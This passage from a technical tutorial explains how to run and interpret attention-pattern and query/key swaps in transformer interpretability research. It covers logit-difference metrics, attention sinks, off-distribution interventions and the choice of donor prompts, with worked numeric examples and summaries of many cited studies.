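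Row totals may also help explain one of Katz and Wolf's results. Their maps come from the backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how to adjust a model. By their formula, each row of a map sums to zero, so adding the map to an attention pattern leaves each row's total at one, although individual weights can become negative. As a baseline, they added averages of ordinary attention patterns, whose rows sum to one. Unless something rescales the result, this pushes the total above one. One of their tasks was to pick the middle of three words, with ten worked examples in the prompt. GPT-2 XL was right in 97% of cases without intervention, in 100% with the backward-pass maps, and in none with the ordinary patterns. The excess weight may partly explain the failure with ordinary patterns, but averaging patterns over many examples could do harm in other ways.

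### Replacing only the query or only the keys

A pattern swap transfers the result of matching queries against keys. To find out whether the query or the keys matter, a researcher can swap in only the donor's query or only its keys, then recompute the head's scores and softmax. The softmax ensures that the new row sums to one.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* uses this swap to study a model that sees a strip of four panels, each with a shape and a letter, and has to name the letter inside a given shape. Suppose the recipient's panels show a star with A, a heart with B, a circle with C and a square with D, and the question is about the star. In the donor's image, the order is circle, square, star, heart, with four other letters, and the question is about the heart. The researchers made the swap at the shape word in the question, where certain heads determine which panel to use. Other heads read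 the letter later.

| Taken from the donor | Predicted answer in this example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | – |
| Queries of 8 heads | B, from the recipient's heart | 81.0% |
| Image keys of 8 heads | C, from the panel where the donor has its star | 83.1% |
| Both, in all of these heads | D, from the panel where the donor has its heart | 95.0% |

So the queries carried the request and the keys carried the layout of the image. The last row of the table is close to a pattern swap in several heads, except that the text tokens kept their own keys. A pattern swap alone would have shown that the heads' attention selects the panel, but not that the request comes from the queries and the layout from the keys.

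Patching queries, as Sen Sharma and colleagues do, also removes the need to line up columns. If the donor listed five colours, its pattern would point to a fifth item that the recipient doesn't have. The donor's query could still find the recipient's last colour, provided the keys mark which item is last.

Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, complicates such patches. Before matching a query with a key, the model rotates both vectors by angles that depend on their positions, so that the score reflects the distance between those positions. For example, suppose a head always reads two positions back, and its query is at position 12 in the donor and position 14 in the recipient. If the researcher copies the donor's query after the rotation, the head will still read position 10, which is now four positions back. The head will read position 12 if the researcher instead copies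 the query before the rotation and lets the model rotate it for position 14.

When the two prompts line up exactly, copying before the rotation gives the same result as copying after it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* copied queries after the rotation, while Sun and colleagues edited keys before the model applied it. A pattern swap needs no rotation because the attention weights are already final, but they still reflect the distances between tokens in the donor prompt.

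Some models also have several heads share one set of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. The model in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads use each set. Each head still has its own queries and therefore its own pattern, so swapping a pattern or patching a query affects only the intended head. Overwriting a stored key or value, however, changes what all four heads receive. For this reason, *Weight Patching* (2026), which copies trained parameters from one model to another, counts only the query and output matrices as belonging to a single head.

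The key patch in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* avoids this problem by leaving the shared copy unchanged. TransformerLens gives each head its own copy of the shared matrices, which makes the swap easier. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes this feature but avoids the problem by swapping outputs instead.

### Choosing what to measure

In the colour example, the natural logit difference is the score for "green" minus the score for "red". Because there are three candidate answers, the researcher should also record "green" minus "gold". Otherwise, a change that raised "green" and "gold" together would look like pure rerouting.

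Models can also prefer one word over another regardless of the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the last layer adds about 1 to the logit of "John" relative to "Mary". The TransformerLens tutorial uses each sentence twice, the second time with the names exchanged, so that this preference cancels out. With colours, the researcher can vary which one comes first and which comes last.

Raw logit differences are hard to compare between prompts, so many researchers convert them to a scale from 0 to 1:

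normalised effect = (swapped − recipient) / (reference − recipient)

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the donor's run as the reference. That works for the paper's output swaps, where success means restoring the donor's answer, but not for a pattern swap in which the donor lists different items, because neither "green" nor "red" appears in "LAST: pink, grey, gold =". A better reference is the ordinary run on "LAST: red, blue, green =". If the logit difference is −4 for the recipient, +4 for this reference and +2 after the swap, the normalised effect is 6 / 8 = 0.75.

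Probability is easier to explain, but it can hide effects. Zhang and Nanda swapped the outputs of individual heads in GPT-2 small on the same kind of sentence about John and Mary. Earlier work had found two heads that push the model away from the right name. Before the patch, the average probability of that name was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a negative effect meant −0.027 or lower. They missed one of the two heads, whose effect was −0.022, when they used probability, but detected both when they used the logit difference. Pattern swaps have the same problem when the answer starts out improbable, as "green" usually does. Measuring probability could show that a head promotes "green", but could hardly show that a head suppresses it.

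Logits and probabilities can rank effects in opposite orders because the change in probability depends on the starting probability. Sun and colleagues edited the keys of one head so that it would attend to a chosen answer option. In Llama-3, this raised the option's logit by 4.1 on average and its probability by 29 percentage points. In OLMo-2, the logit rose by only 2.9, but the probability rose by 51 points.

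The third option is to record the model's actual answer. This best fits a table of predicted answers, and it reveals cases in which "green" overtakes "red" but an unrelated word scores higher than both. To find these cases, the researcher has to check the whole vocabulary, not just the candidates. However, exact answers can miss partial effects. If a swap moves the logit difference from −4 to −0.5, the answer is still "red", and the head appears to do nothing.

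*How VLMs Plan What's Next* combines the two measures. The researchers patched each of the model's 1,152 heads separately and ranked them by the change in the logit difference, which registers even small contributions. They then patched the top-ranked heads together and recorded the model's top choice from the whole vocabulary, counting anything other than the five predicted letters as a miss. They usually kept the smallest group that produced the predicted letter in at least 80% of cases and tested that group on new pairs of prompts. Every answer in their task is a single token, so one prediction is enough to score each case.

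## How an unfamiliar pattern can mislead

A donor's pattern can change the recipient's answer even if the head doesn't affect that answer on ordinary inputs. The risk is highest with a cross-task donor, because its important words are usually at different positions from the recipient's.

A shorter version of the colour prompt, "FIRST red blue green =", has six tokens, including the start token that many models put before every text. At the "=" sign, one head normally puts 0.60 of its weight on the start token and 0.30 on "red". The matched donor is "LAST pink grey gold =". The foreign donor, "The city Lyon is in", comes from a task about naming countries. On that prompt, the head puts 0.70 of its weight on "Lyon", the fourth token.

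| Source of the row | start | task | red | blue | green | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's own run | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Matched donor | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Foreign donor | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Suppose the value vectors of the three colours each have length 10 and are orthogonal, so that none of them points even partly in the direction of another. Suppose also that the other three value vectors are zero. If we ignore the output projection, the head's write (the vector it adds to the residual stream) has one component per colour, equal to 10 times the weight on that colour:

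- own row: (3.0, 0.2, 0.2), with length √(3.0² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 3.01
- matched donor: (0.2, 0.2, 3.0), with length 3.01
- foreign donor: (1.0, 7.0, 0.5), with length 7.09

The matched donor turns the write from "red" to "green" and leaves its length unchanged, as we would expect if the head selects the item to copy. The foreign donor makes the write more than twice as long and points it almost entirely at "blue". None of the explanations in the earlier table predicts "blue", which isn't the original answer, the last item or the donor's answer, "France".

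### Weight on positions that do not correspond

"Blue" receives the weight only because it is the fourth token, as "Lyon" was in the donor. The same coincidence can also produce the predicted answer. In "Tell me where Lyon is", the place name is the fifth token. If the head again put most of its weight on the place name, the swap would favour "green", the answer we predicted for a head that selects the last item, even though the donor contains no request for a last item. Repeating the swap with the place name in other positions would reveal the coincidence, because the answer would change with the name's position.

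### Values that the head does not normally read

A head computes a value vector for every position, including those it never attends to. If its weight on a position is always close to zero, training does little to make that value vector useful, or even harmless. In the example, the value vector for "FIRST" is zero, but suppose it had length 10 and pointed towards some unrelated word. The recipient's weight of 0.05 would add only 0.5 in that direction, while a donor that put 0.70 on its second token would add 7.

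A value vector that is useful at one position can be harmful at another. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of characters. After one of three trigger characters, the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. After any other character, the next one depended only on the current character. The trained model's single head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start token everywhere else, where the MLP could make the prediction alone. If we installed a trigger's attention row at an ordinary character, the head would copy the preceding character where it isn't useful, and the output would look like a sensible prediction for a trigger.

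### Attention taken from the first token

Because each row must sum to one, a head with nothing to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. The sink's value vector is usually so small that the head's output is close to zero. When Guo and colleagues ran the language model OLMo-7B on two short sentences about the weather, the first token and a full stop together received, on average, more than 90% of the attention in layer 24.

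Guo and colleagues attribute sinks to two tendencies that reinforce each other during training. The softmax shifts weight towards tokens with small value vectors, and the extra weight makes training shrink those vectors further. When they replaced the softmax in their small model with a function whose weights need not sum to one, the sink did not form. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they prevent over-mixing, in which each position absorbs too much information from the others.

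In the colour example, the foreign row takes 0.55 of the weight away from the start token. The total weight on the colours rises from 0.34 to 0.85, although both rows sum to one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives the general bound that a head's output cannot be longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of its value vectors. Here the bound rises from 3.4 to 8.5. Checking that the new row sums to one therefore doesn't rule out an oversized output.

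In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when heads lose their sink in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. They altered attention and values directly, without using a donor's pattern. For sinks with very small value vectors, setting the value to zero or replacing it with a sink value from another image had little effect on the model's final representations. Removing the attention to the sink, or giving the sink an ordinary value vector, was much more disruptive. These heads need a position that can receive attention while adding little to their output, and a donor's pattern can shift attention away from that position.

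A cross-task donor can also activate a head that the recipient's task doesn't use. Guo and colleagues describe a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text but to other tokens on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero hardly affected the model's predictions on Wikipedia but clearly worsened them on code. Installing the pattern from code on a Wikipedia passage would make the head write values that it doesn't normally write there. A changed answer would show that these values can disrupt the model's predictions, but not that the head helps to predict Wikipedia text. Installing the Wikipedia pattern on code would make the model do worse because the head had stopped contributing, even if the new pattern didn't reroute any information.

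However, Fesser and colleagues also found sinks with value vectors of ordinary length, mostly in deeper layers. With these sinks, the head adds nearly the same vector at every position. Setting the value vectors to zero or removing the attention to the sinks substantially changed the model's representations. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that handle images and text. At the layer where image sinks were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Removing them left the outputs of most models unchanged but altered Gemma-4's.

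Before assuming that attention to the first token adds little to a head's output, a researcher should therefore measure that token's value vector. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. If the sink carries information, swapping in a pattern from another input also removes a contribution that the rest of the model normally uses.

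### A larger write shrinks everything else

Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer and again before computing the final scores, rescaling it to a standard size. If one head's output grows, every other contribution becomes a smaller share of the total.

Suppose everything else in the residual stream at the "=" sign adds up to a vector of length 10 that is orthogonal to our head's write. With the head's own row, the total length is √(10² + 3.01²) = 10.44. With the foreign row, it is √(10² + 7.09²) = 12.26. After normalisation, all the other contributions are therefore 15% smaller, so the components that made them appear weaker even though the swap did not change their outputs. For example, a component that added 2.0 to an answer's score now adds only 1.7.

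The effect of rescaling depends on the length of the residual stream. If the rest of the stream had length 100, the same swap would shrink the other contributions by only 0.2%. Rescaling therefore matters little when a researcher swaps the pattern of one head with a modest output in a large model, but it can matter when many heads change together or when one head's output is unusually long.

### Later layers meet a combination that never occurs

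Even the matched donor doesn't put the whole model into an ordinary state. After the swap, the head writes "green", but the residual stream at the "=" sign may still contain the instruction "FIRST". On an ordinary prompt, the later layers would not receive that instruction together with strong support for the last colour.

The closest evidence on this problem comes from a true pattern swap by Variengien and Winsor. They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories followed by a question about the season, then tried to make it name the main character instead. For each of these recipient prompts, they wrote a reference prompt with the same story followed by a question about the character. In the recipient run, they replaced every head's attention weights on the story with those from the reference run, then rescaled the rows to sum to one.

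This donor seems about as well matched as a donor could be, since the story is identical and the model answers the new question normally. Yet the average probability of the character's name reached only 0.14, while the probability of the season fell from 0.51 before any intervention to 0.06. The new patterns removed the old answer without installing the new one. When Variengien and Winsor instead replaced the whole residual stream at the last position with one from a run that asked about the character, the name had a probability of 0.69.

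Variengien and Winsor then compared each component's direct contribution to the final scores. After the pattern swap, the attention heads contributed about 9% more than in the reference run, but the MLPs contributed 26% less. They suggest that late MLPs still receive the question about the season, detect the mismatch and lower the name's score. The drop would also fit a simpler explanation, in which the MLPs add their usual support only when they receive the new question, which a pattern swap doesn't supply. In either case, a weak result from a well-matched donor doesn't show that the heads' patterns are unimportant.

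### Signs that a pattern is out of place

Several quick measurements can show whether a pattern suits the recipient. To calculate the distances below, we assume that on ordinary colour lists the head always attends to one colour with weight 0.30 and to each of the other two with weight 0.02.

| Measurement | Own row | Matched donor | Foreign donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first token | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
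| Entropy of the row | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Length of the write | 3.01 | 3.01 | 7.09 |
| Distance to the nearest ordinary write | 0 | 0 | 4.09 |

Weight on the first token is the easiest property to check. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) counts a head as having a sink if the first token attracts at least 30% of its attention. For a pattern swap, comparing the new weight with the same head's range on many ordinary recipients is more informative, because a fall from 0.60 to 0.05 is alarming in this head but might be normal in another.

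Entropy measures how spread out a row is. To calculate it, we multiply each weight by its natural logarithm, add up the products and reverse the sign. The result is zero when all the weight is on one token and 1.79 when six tokens share it equally. Entropy does not reveal the problem in this example, because the foreign row is about as concentrated as the recipient's row, but on a different token. It is more useful for detecting a donor whose attention is far more diffuse than the recipient's.

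The length of a head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, provide some evidence that this makes output length a better guide to what a head is doing. They compared twelve ways of identifying heads that contribute nothing on a given input, including first-token weight, entropy and output length. They set the selected heads' outputs to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On average, they could remove more than 12% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. A head's average output length, relative to other heads in its layer, was the best measure in 8 of 14 models and among the best three in 13. First-token weight alone missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average. The experiments removed outputs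 rather than swapping patterns, but they show that attention weights can be a misleading measure of how active a head is.

A write's distance from ordinary writes depends on its direction as well as its length. The foreign write is 4.09 away from the nearest ordinary write, the one for "blue", while two ordinary writes are 3.96 apart. Most of the 4.09 comes from the difference in length, since the foreign write points in almost exactly the same direction as the "blue" write.

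Another run can separate the effect of the write's length from the effect of position. The researcher gives the start token its usual weight of 0.60 and scales down the foreign row's other weights in proportion. The write still points at "blue", but its length is 2.98, close to normal. If the answer returns to "red", the oversized write probably caused the change. If the answer stays "blue", the mismatch in positions is enough to explain the change.

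### Comparing the swap with a natural run

The measurements above show whether the head's output is unusual, but not how the rest of the model should behave if the hypothesis is right. To learn that, a researcher needs a natural run that the altered run should resemble, which in the colour example is the run on "LAST red blue green =". If the swap makes the model select the last item in its usual way, the later heads and MLPs should behave much as they do in that run.

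Variengien and Winsor made this comparison for their residual-stream patch. They looked at the heads that contribute most directly to the answer in three runs: the recipient before the patch, the recipient after it, and the reference prompt. Before the patch, certain heads attended to the season and promoted it. After the patch, these heads nearly stopped doing so, and other heads attended to the character's name. The second group's attention to the name was on average 7% lower than in the reference run, and their direct contribution was 11% lower. So the patch produced the expected answer and also put the late heads into nearly their ordinary state. The same kind of comparison revealed the missing MLP contribution in the pattern swap.

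The comparison should include components that the swap didn't directly change. The altered head's attention pattern matches the donor's by construction, so that match isn't evidence.

With the foreign donor, there is no natural input to compare the altered run against. No ordinary prompt makes the model treat a list of colours the way it treats "The city Lyon is in". If a researcher can't write down a natural input that the altered run should resemble, the swap doesn't test a clear prediction. Choosing a donor closer to the recipient usually fixes this.

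### The dispute over altered attention weights

Researchers debated a related problem in 2019. Jain and Wallace had concluded that the learned attention weights did not explain a model's prediction, because very different weights could yield nearly the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each input without asking whether any trained model would produce such weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights chosen separately may tell us little about how the trained parts work together. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to give similar predictions with different attention. They also tested both sets of weights in a simpler network that processed each word separately. The network performed better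 with the original weights, which suggests that those weights had captured something about the words. On some datasets, however, a model with uniform weights did about as well as one with learned attention, so those datasets could not be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions.

The objection also applies to a pattern taken from another input. Jain and Wallace drew their conclusion from an output that stayed the same, while a researcher who swaps patterns draws one from an output that changes. Both inferences are weak if the head would never produce those weights on that input.

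### When leaving the distribution is harmless

Some unfamiliar patterns do not change the head's output. In the example, moving 0.50 of the attention weight from the start token to the task word has no effect, because both tokens' value vectors are zero. Rejecting such a swap only because its pattern is unusual would be a mistake.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a general version of this point in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. For many purposes, a departure from the model's ordinary states is harmless if the computation that follows gives the same result with or without it. They also show that such departures are common. If a model's ordinary states filled a circle of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both be on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) would give (1, 1),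 which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, even though neither coordinate is unusual by itself. A pattern swap can likewise produce an unusual output by combining a pattern and value vectors that are each ordinary by themselves.

The dangerous departures use what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after an intervention. Their example is a small network that classifies inputs as A or B. Only the first two of its three hidden units are ever active on ordinary class A inputs. They took a class B input and added the average difference between the two classes. The output switched to A as intended, but only because the third unit became active. When they moved the altered state back among the ordinary class A states, the third unit became inactive and the output was no longer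 A.

#### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2023 for subspace patching, which replaces an activation only along a chosen direction. A toy network shows how the problem arises. Its input x is either 1 or −1, and it has three hidden numbers. The first equals x and determines the output. The second also equals x but does not affect the output. The third is always zero on ordinary inputs, but a nonzero value would change the output by three times that value.

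With x = 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 1, 0) and the output is 1. With x = −1, they are (−1, −1, 0) and the output is −1. If we patch from the second run into the first, but only along the direction in which the second and third numbers increase together, the hidden numbers become (1, 0, −1) and the output becomes 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2. The output now has the donor's sign, but the first number, which the network normally uses, is still 1, so the change of sign doesn't show that we found where the network stores x. The patch used variation in the second number, which doesn't affect the output, to change the third, which is normally 0.

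Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues on that point, and others have since tried to measure it.

#### Can distance reveal the wrong mechanism?

In a real model, we usually don't know which successful interventions used the normal mechanism. To create cases where they did know, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt. By switching them off after an intervention, Liu and Chen could see whether the new answer had depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions, mostly replacing or shifting residual-stream states, and did not swap any attention patterns.

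Liu and Chen first asked whether distance from ordinary states identifies successes that used a planted pathway. Distance to the nearest ordinary state scored between 0.20 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", it scored below chance for every model, because the misleading successes were on average closer to ordinary states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small, typical-looking shift, whereas the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. A short distance therefore doesn't guarantee that a swap used the head's normal route. A long distance is a reason to investigate but not proof that the swap used another route.

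Their alternative measures what happens after the intervention. They recorded the range of each MLP neuron in ordinary runs that gave the same answer. They then repeated the intervention with the later neurons held within those ranges and measured how much of the preference for the answer disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

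The results in the unmodified models were mostly reassuring. At most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their ordinary range, and none did when the full state was patched. The main exception was a set of directions that an optimiser found in Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen barred it from using the most obvious ones. On a grammar task, about 30% of the successes with these directions looked suspicious. The test can also miss unusual combinations of neurons and doesn't cover pathways that run through attention, so it can't rule out hidden pathways after a pattern swap.

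#### What this means for a pattern swap

A pattern swap has two advantages over subspace patching. First, the head's result is an average of the recipient's own value vectors, so before the output projection it can't be longer than the longest of them, while a subspace patch has no such limit. Second, a pattern swap doesn't require an optimiser to search for a direction that produces the desired answer. That search is risky. When Liu and Chen let an optimiser find directions in models with planted pathways that affected individual neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. A researcher who tries hundreds of heads and donors and reports only the combination that works reintroduces some of this risk.

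Whether an unusual state invalidates the test depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In the colour example, the result from the foreign donor could support the claim that the head can push the model towards "blue", even by an unusual route, because that claim concerns only what the head can be made to do. It can't support the claim that the head normally selects the item to copy, because the head's own rule never chose "blue" on a colour list.

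Claims about the normal mechanism also need to hold across different recipients. Grant and colleagues show that an intervention can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extended version of their small network, the altered state produced class A when a separate context signal was below 0.75 and class C when it was above. Without the intervention, the signal had to reach 1 to produce class C. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the model from its ordinary states and testing the intervention in several contexts. For the colour lists, that means varying the colours, their order and the surrounding text, and comparing each altered run with its own reference.

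## Choosing the donor input

Any difference between the donor and recipient prompts can change the attention pattern. If the prompts differ only in their instruction and the answer changes after the swap, the instruction is the likely reason. If they also differ in their items and sentence structure, any of the three could be responsible. But if the donor is so similar that its pattern is almost the same as the recipient's, the swap has almost no effect and doesn't test what the head does.

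### Five kinds of donor

The recipient is again "FIRST: red, blue, green =", and a researcher suspects that one head selects the item to copy. If it does, every donor in the table except the unrelated prompt should make the model answer "green". The table lists donors from nearest to farthest, with averages last because a researcher can average over any of the other kinds.

| Donor | Example | If the model answers "green" | If it doesn't |
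|---|---|---|---|
| One variable changed | "LAST: red, blue, green =" | The instruction can act through this head's pattern | Other heads may select the item too, or the instruction takes another route |
| Different task word | "LONGEST: pink, grey, orange =" | The pattern selects an item, whatever the reason for choosing it | The model may also use other heads for "LONGEST" |
| Different task, similar format | "ODD: cat, dog, bus =" | The same, for a wider range of tasks | Any difference between the prompts may be responsible |
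| Unrelated prompt | "The city Lyon is in" | Probably a coincidence of positions | We learn almost nothing |
| Average over many prompts | Mean pattern from 200 "LAST" lists | The head's typical pattern is enough | The pattern may depend on the items, or averaging may have blurred it |

The first donor's answer is also "green", so the companion output swap needs a donor with different colours, such as "LAST: pink, grey, gold =". The pattern swap is worth running with both donors. If the results differ, the head's pattern depends on the colours as well as the instruction.

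The second and third donors are cross-task donors that move the target item, so the researcher can check that the answer follows it. "ODD: cat, bus, dog =" should make the model answer "blue", and "ODD: bus, cat, dog =" should leave the answer at "red". A coincidence of positions is unlikely to produce all three results.

Negative results are harder to interpret the more the donor differs from the original prompt, partly because the head may be inactive on the donor. An inactive head may put nearly all its attention on the first token, so swapping in that pattern mostly switches the head off. If the model still answers "red", it can do so without this head on this prompt, but a different pattern might still have changed the answer.

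### Changing one variable at a time

An arithmetic task shows most clearly that the right variable matters. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counting from zero on the right. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0, the answer is 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15.

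The token for D comes after N and B, so the model's internal state at that position can combine all three. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the values in an internal state, and recovered N divided by B^D there almost perfectly. The model therefore seemed to compute this quotient at the D token and pass it to the positions where it writes the answer.

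To test this, they gave each recipient three donors, each differing in one variable. For the example above, the donors could be:

| Variable changed | Donor | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | N = 254, B = 16, D = 0 | 14 |
| B | N = 255, B = 10, D = 0 | 5 |
| D | N = 255, B = 16, D = 2 | 0 |

A donor with D = 1 would not be useful here because its answer is also 15. Darade and Thorat required every donor's answer to differ from the recipient's.

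They replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from the D token, in every layer. This can change both how much attention the token receives and what the model copies from it, so it isn't a pattern swap. With donors that differed only in N or only in B, the model kept the recipient's answer in every case. With donors that differed only in D, it gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. The answer positions evidently read D from the D token, not the quotient. A donor that differed in all three variables would also have changed most answers, which could have been mistaken for evidence that they read the quotient there.

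What the donor shares with the recipient also affects which parts of a model look important. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) studied how GPT-2 small recalls facts, using prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". They replaced the whole output of an attention layer or MLP at the last token, so these were not pattern swaps either. Their score is the average squared change in the logit difference, divided by twice the variance of the logit difference across prompts. It is 0 if the swap has no effect, and would be about 1 if the swap gave each prompt the logit difference of another prompt drawn at random.

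When the donor and recipient differed in both subject and relation (such as "is owned by"), the first MLP scored 0.214 and the tenth attention layer scored 0.067. When they shared the subject, the first MLP still scored 0.172, but the attention layer's score fell to 0.014. When they shared the relation, the first MLP's score fell to 0.081, while the attention layer's hardly changed. Someone who used only same-subject donors might have concluded that the attention layer did almost nothing.

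Zhang and Nanda found a similar effect when they swapped the outputs of single heads on sentences about John and Mary. When the two prompts differed in the second mention of "John", they detected at most one of the three heads that copy the right name into the answer. When the prompts differed in the earlier names, they found all three with almost every method they tried. They suggest that changing the second mention traces the name the model should output, or that name's position, while changing the earlier names traces where the model processes the names themselves.

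A pattern swap would probably work better with the other contrast, where the second mention changes from "John" to "Mary". The three heads attend to the name that the model should output, so this change moves the right answer to a different position and the pattern changes with it. If the donor instead uses different names in the same places, the heads should produce nearly the same pattern for both prompts. Swapping it would then have little effect, even if that donor works well for output swaps.

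### Nearer donors are not always safer

If near donors are safer than distant ones, results might change steadily as the distance grows. Guo, Du and Chen tested this on 500 factual prompts. They measured the distance between two prompts by comparing their logit differences and each layer's direct contribution to the output. They first used the nearest prompt as the donor, then drew donors from the 5 nearest, and so on up to the 100 nearest, and finally at random from all the prompts.

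| Component | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP | 0.124 | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.137 | 0.189 | 0.154 | 0.167 |
| Tenth attention layer | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.057 | 0.048 |

Neither row has a clear trend, and the first MLP always scores higher. On this task, a random factual prompt worked about as well as the nearest one.

This result may not carry over to pattern swaps. An attention row from a donor with a different layout sends weight to the wrong words, whereas a layer's output at the last token has no positions to line up. All 500 prompts belonged to one task, and the distance measure ignored wording and layout. For "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", one of the near donors was "Cologne Carnival can be found in", which shares neither subject nor relation. The score measures only how far the output moved, not whether it moved towards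 a predicted answer.

Guo, Du and Chen then took donors from a different task, the sentences about John and Mary. In the tenth attention layer, these donors scored 0.083, compared with 0.044 for near factual donors and 0.048 for random ones. The swap reversed the sign of the logit difference in 12.8% of cases, compared with 6.6% for near donors. In the first MLP, the cross-task donors scored 0.196 and the near ones 0.181, a difference well within the margin of error.

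The attention layer may have shown a larger effect because the swap put an unwanted name into a factual prompt, since the same layer carries names on the John and Mary sentences. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that the layer matters more for recalling facts than the near donors suggested.

Distance can matter a lot in other settings. On a third task, where the model continues a repeated sequence, swapping the output of the first MLP pushed the score above 1, which Guo, Du and Chen treat as a sign that the model is off distribution. In one example, the right word, "refining", fell from first place to 3,408th, and words from the donor's prompt took its place.

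#### Random noise instead of another prompt

Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the important words instead of writing a second prompt, then compare the noisy run with the ordinary one. Zhang and Nanda compared this method to replacing an important word with a similar one. In both cases, they copied activations from the ordinary run into the altered run, so the noise was in the recipient, not the donor.

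On ordinary John and Mary sentences, the three name-copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacing a word swapped the roles of the two names but otherwise left this behaviour unchanged. Adding noise made the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the values of certain earlier heads brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 after a word replacement, but only to 0.49 after noise.

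The choice also affected which components looked important. Under noise, a head that normally helps to detect the repeated name seemed to make the model worse. In a separate experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with word replacement. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists.

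These experiments swapped outputs and values, but the split of 0.26 to 0.21 is a direct reason to be careful with pattern swaps too, because a noisy donor would supply a pattern that the head doesn't normally produce on such sentences.

### The case for cross-task donors

A donor from the same task may not change where a head attends. On "FIRST" lists, our head attends to the first item whatever the colours are, so every "FIRST" donor supplies nearly the same attention row. Only a donor with a different instruction shifts the weight to another item. If donor patterns make the model carry out the donor's task on the recipient's items for many pairs of tasks, then where the head attends probably determines much of which task the model performs.

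The best evidence of this kind comes from the graph models of Wu and colleagues. Swapping attention patterns between one-step and two-step runs usually switched the number of steps the model took. Both runs had the same input and initial internal state, and a learned map then steered them towards different tasks. The positions therefore matched exactly, and the donor differed from the recipient only in the task. This is rarely possible in an ordinary language model, where changing the task usually means changing the text.

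Sen Sharma and colleagues tried more distant donors by replacing queries. For example, they took the query from a prompt asking for the fruit in a list and put it into a prompt asking how many vehicles were in another list. If the query carries the category, the model should now count the fruits. They report that such transfers work to some extent between tasks, languages and list layouts. In a pattern swap, a different language or layout would usually put the items in different positions, so a failed swap would be weaker evidence about what the head does.

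The effect didn't extend to every task, though. Sen Sharma and colleagues chose heads using categories of objects, then tested them on other criteria. Replacing the heads' queries gave the expected item in 84% of cases when the criterion was a person's profession and 50% when it was nationality, but only 4% when it was rhyme. A researcher who had tried only a rhyming task would have concluded that these heads didn't select items.

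### The case against cross-task donors

Prompts for different tasks usually also differ in wording, answer format and layout. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) show how much the answer format alone can matter. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct prompts with five worked examples of a task, such as writing words in capitals, followed by a new input. They averaged the residual stream over ten donor prompts and inserted the averages into a recipient prompt for another task. They counted a transfer if the model then gave the correct answer for the donor's task.

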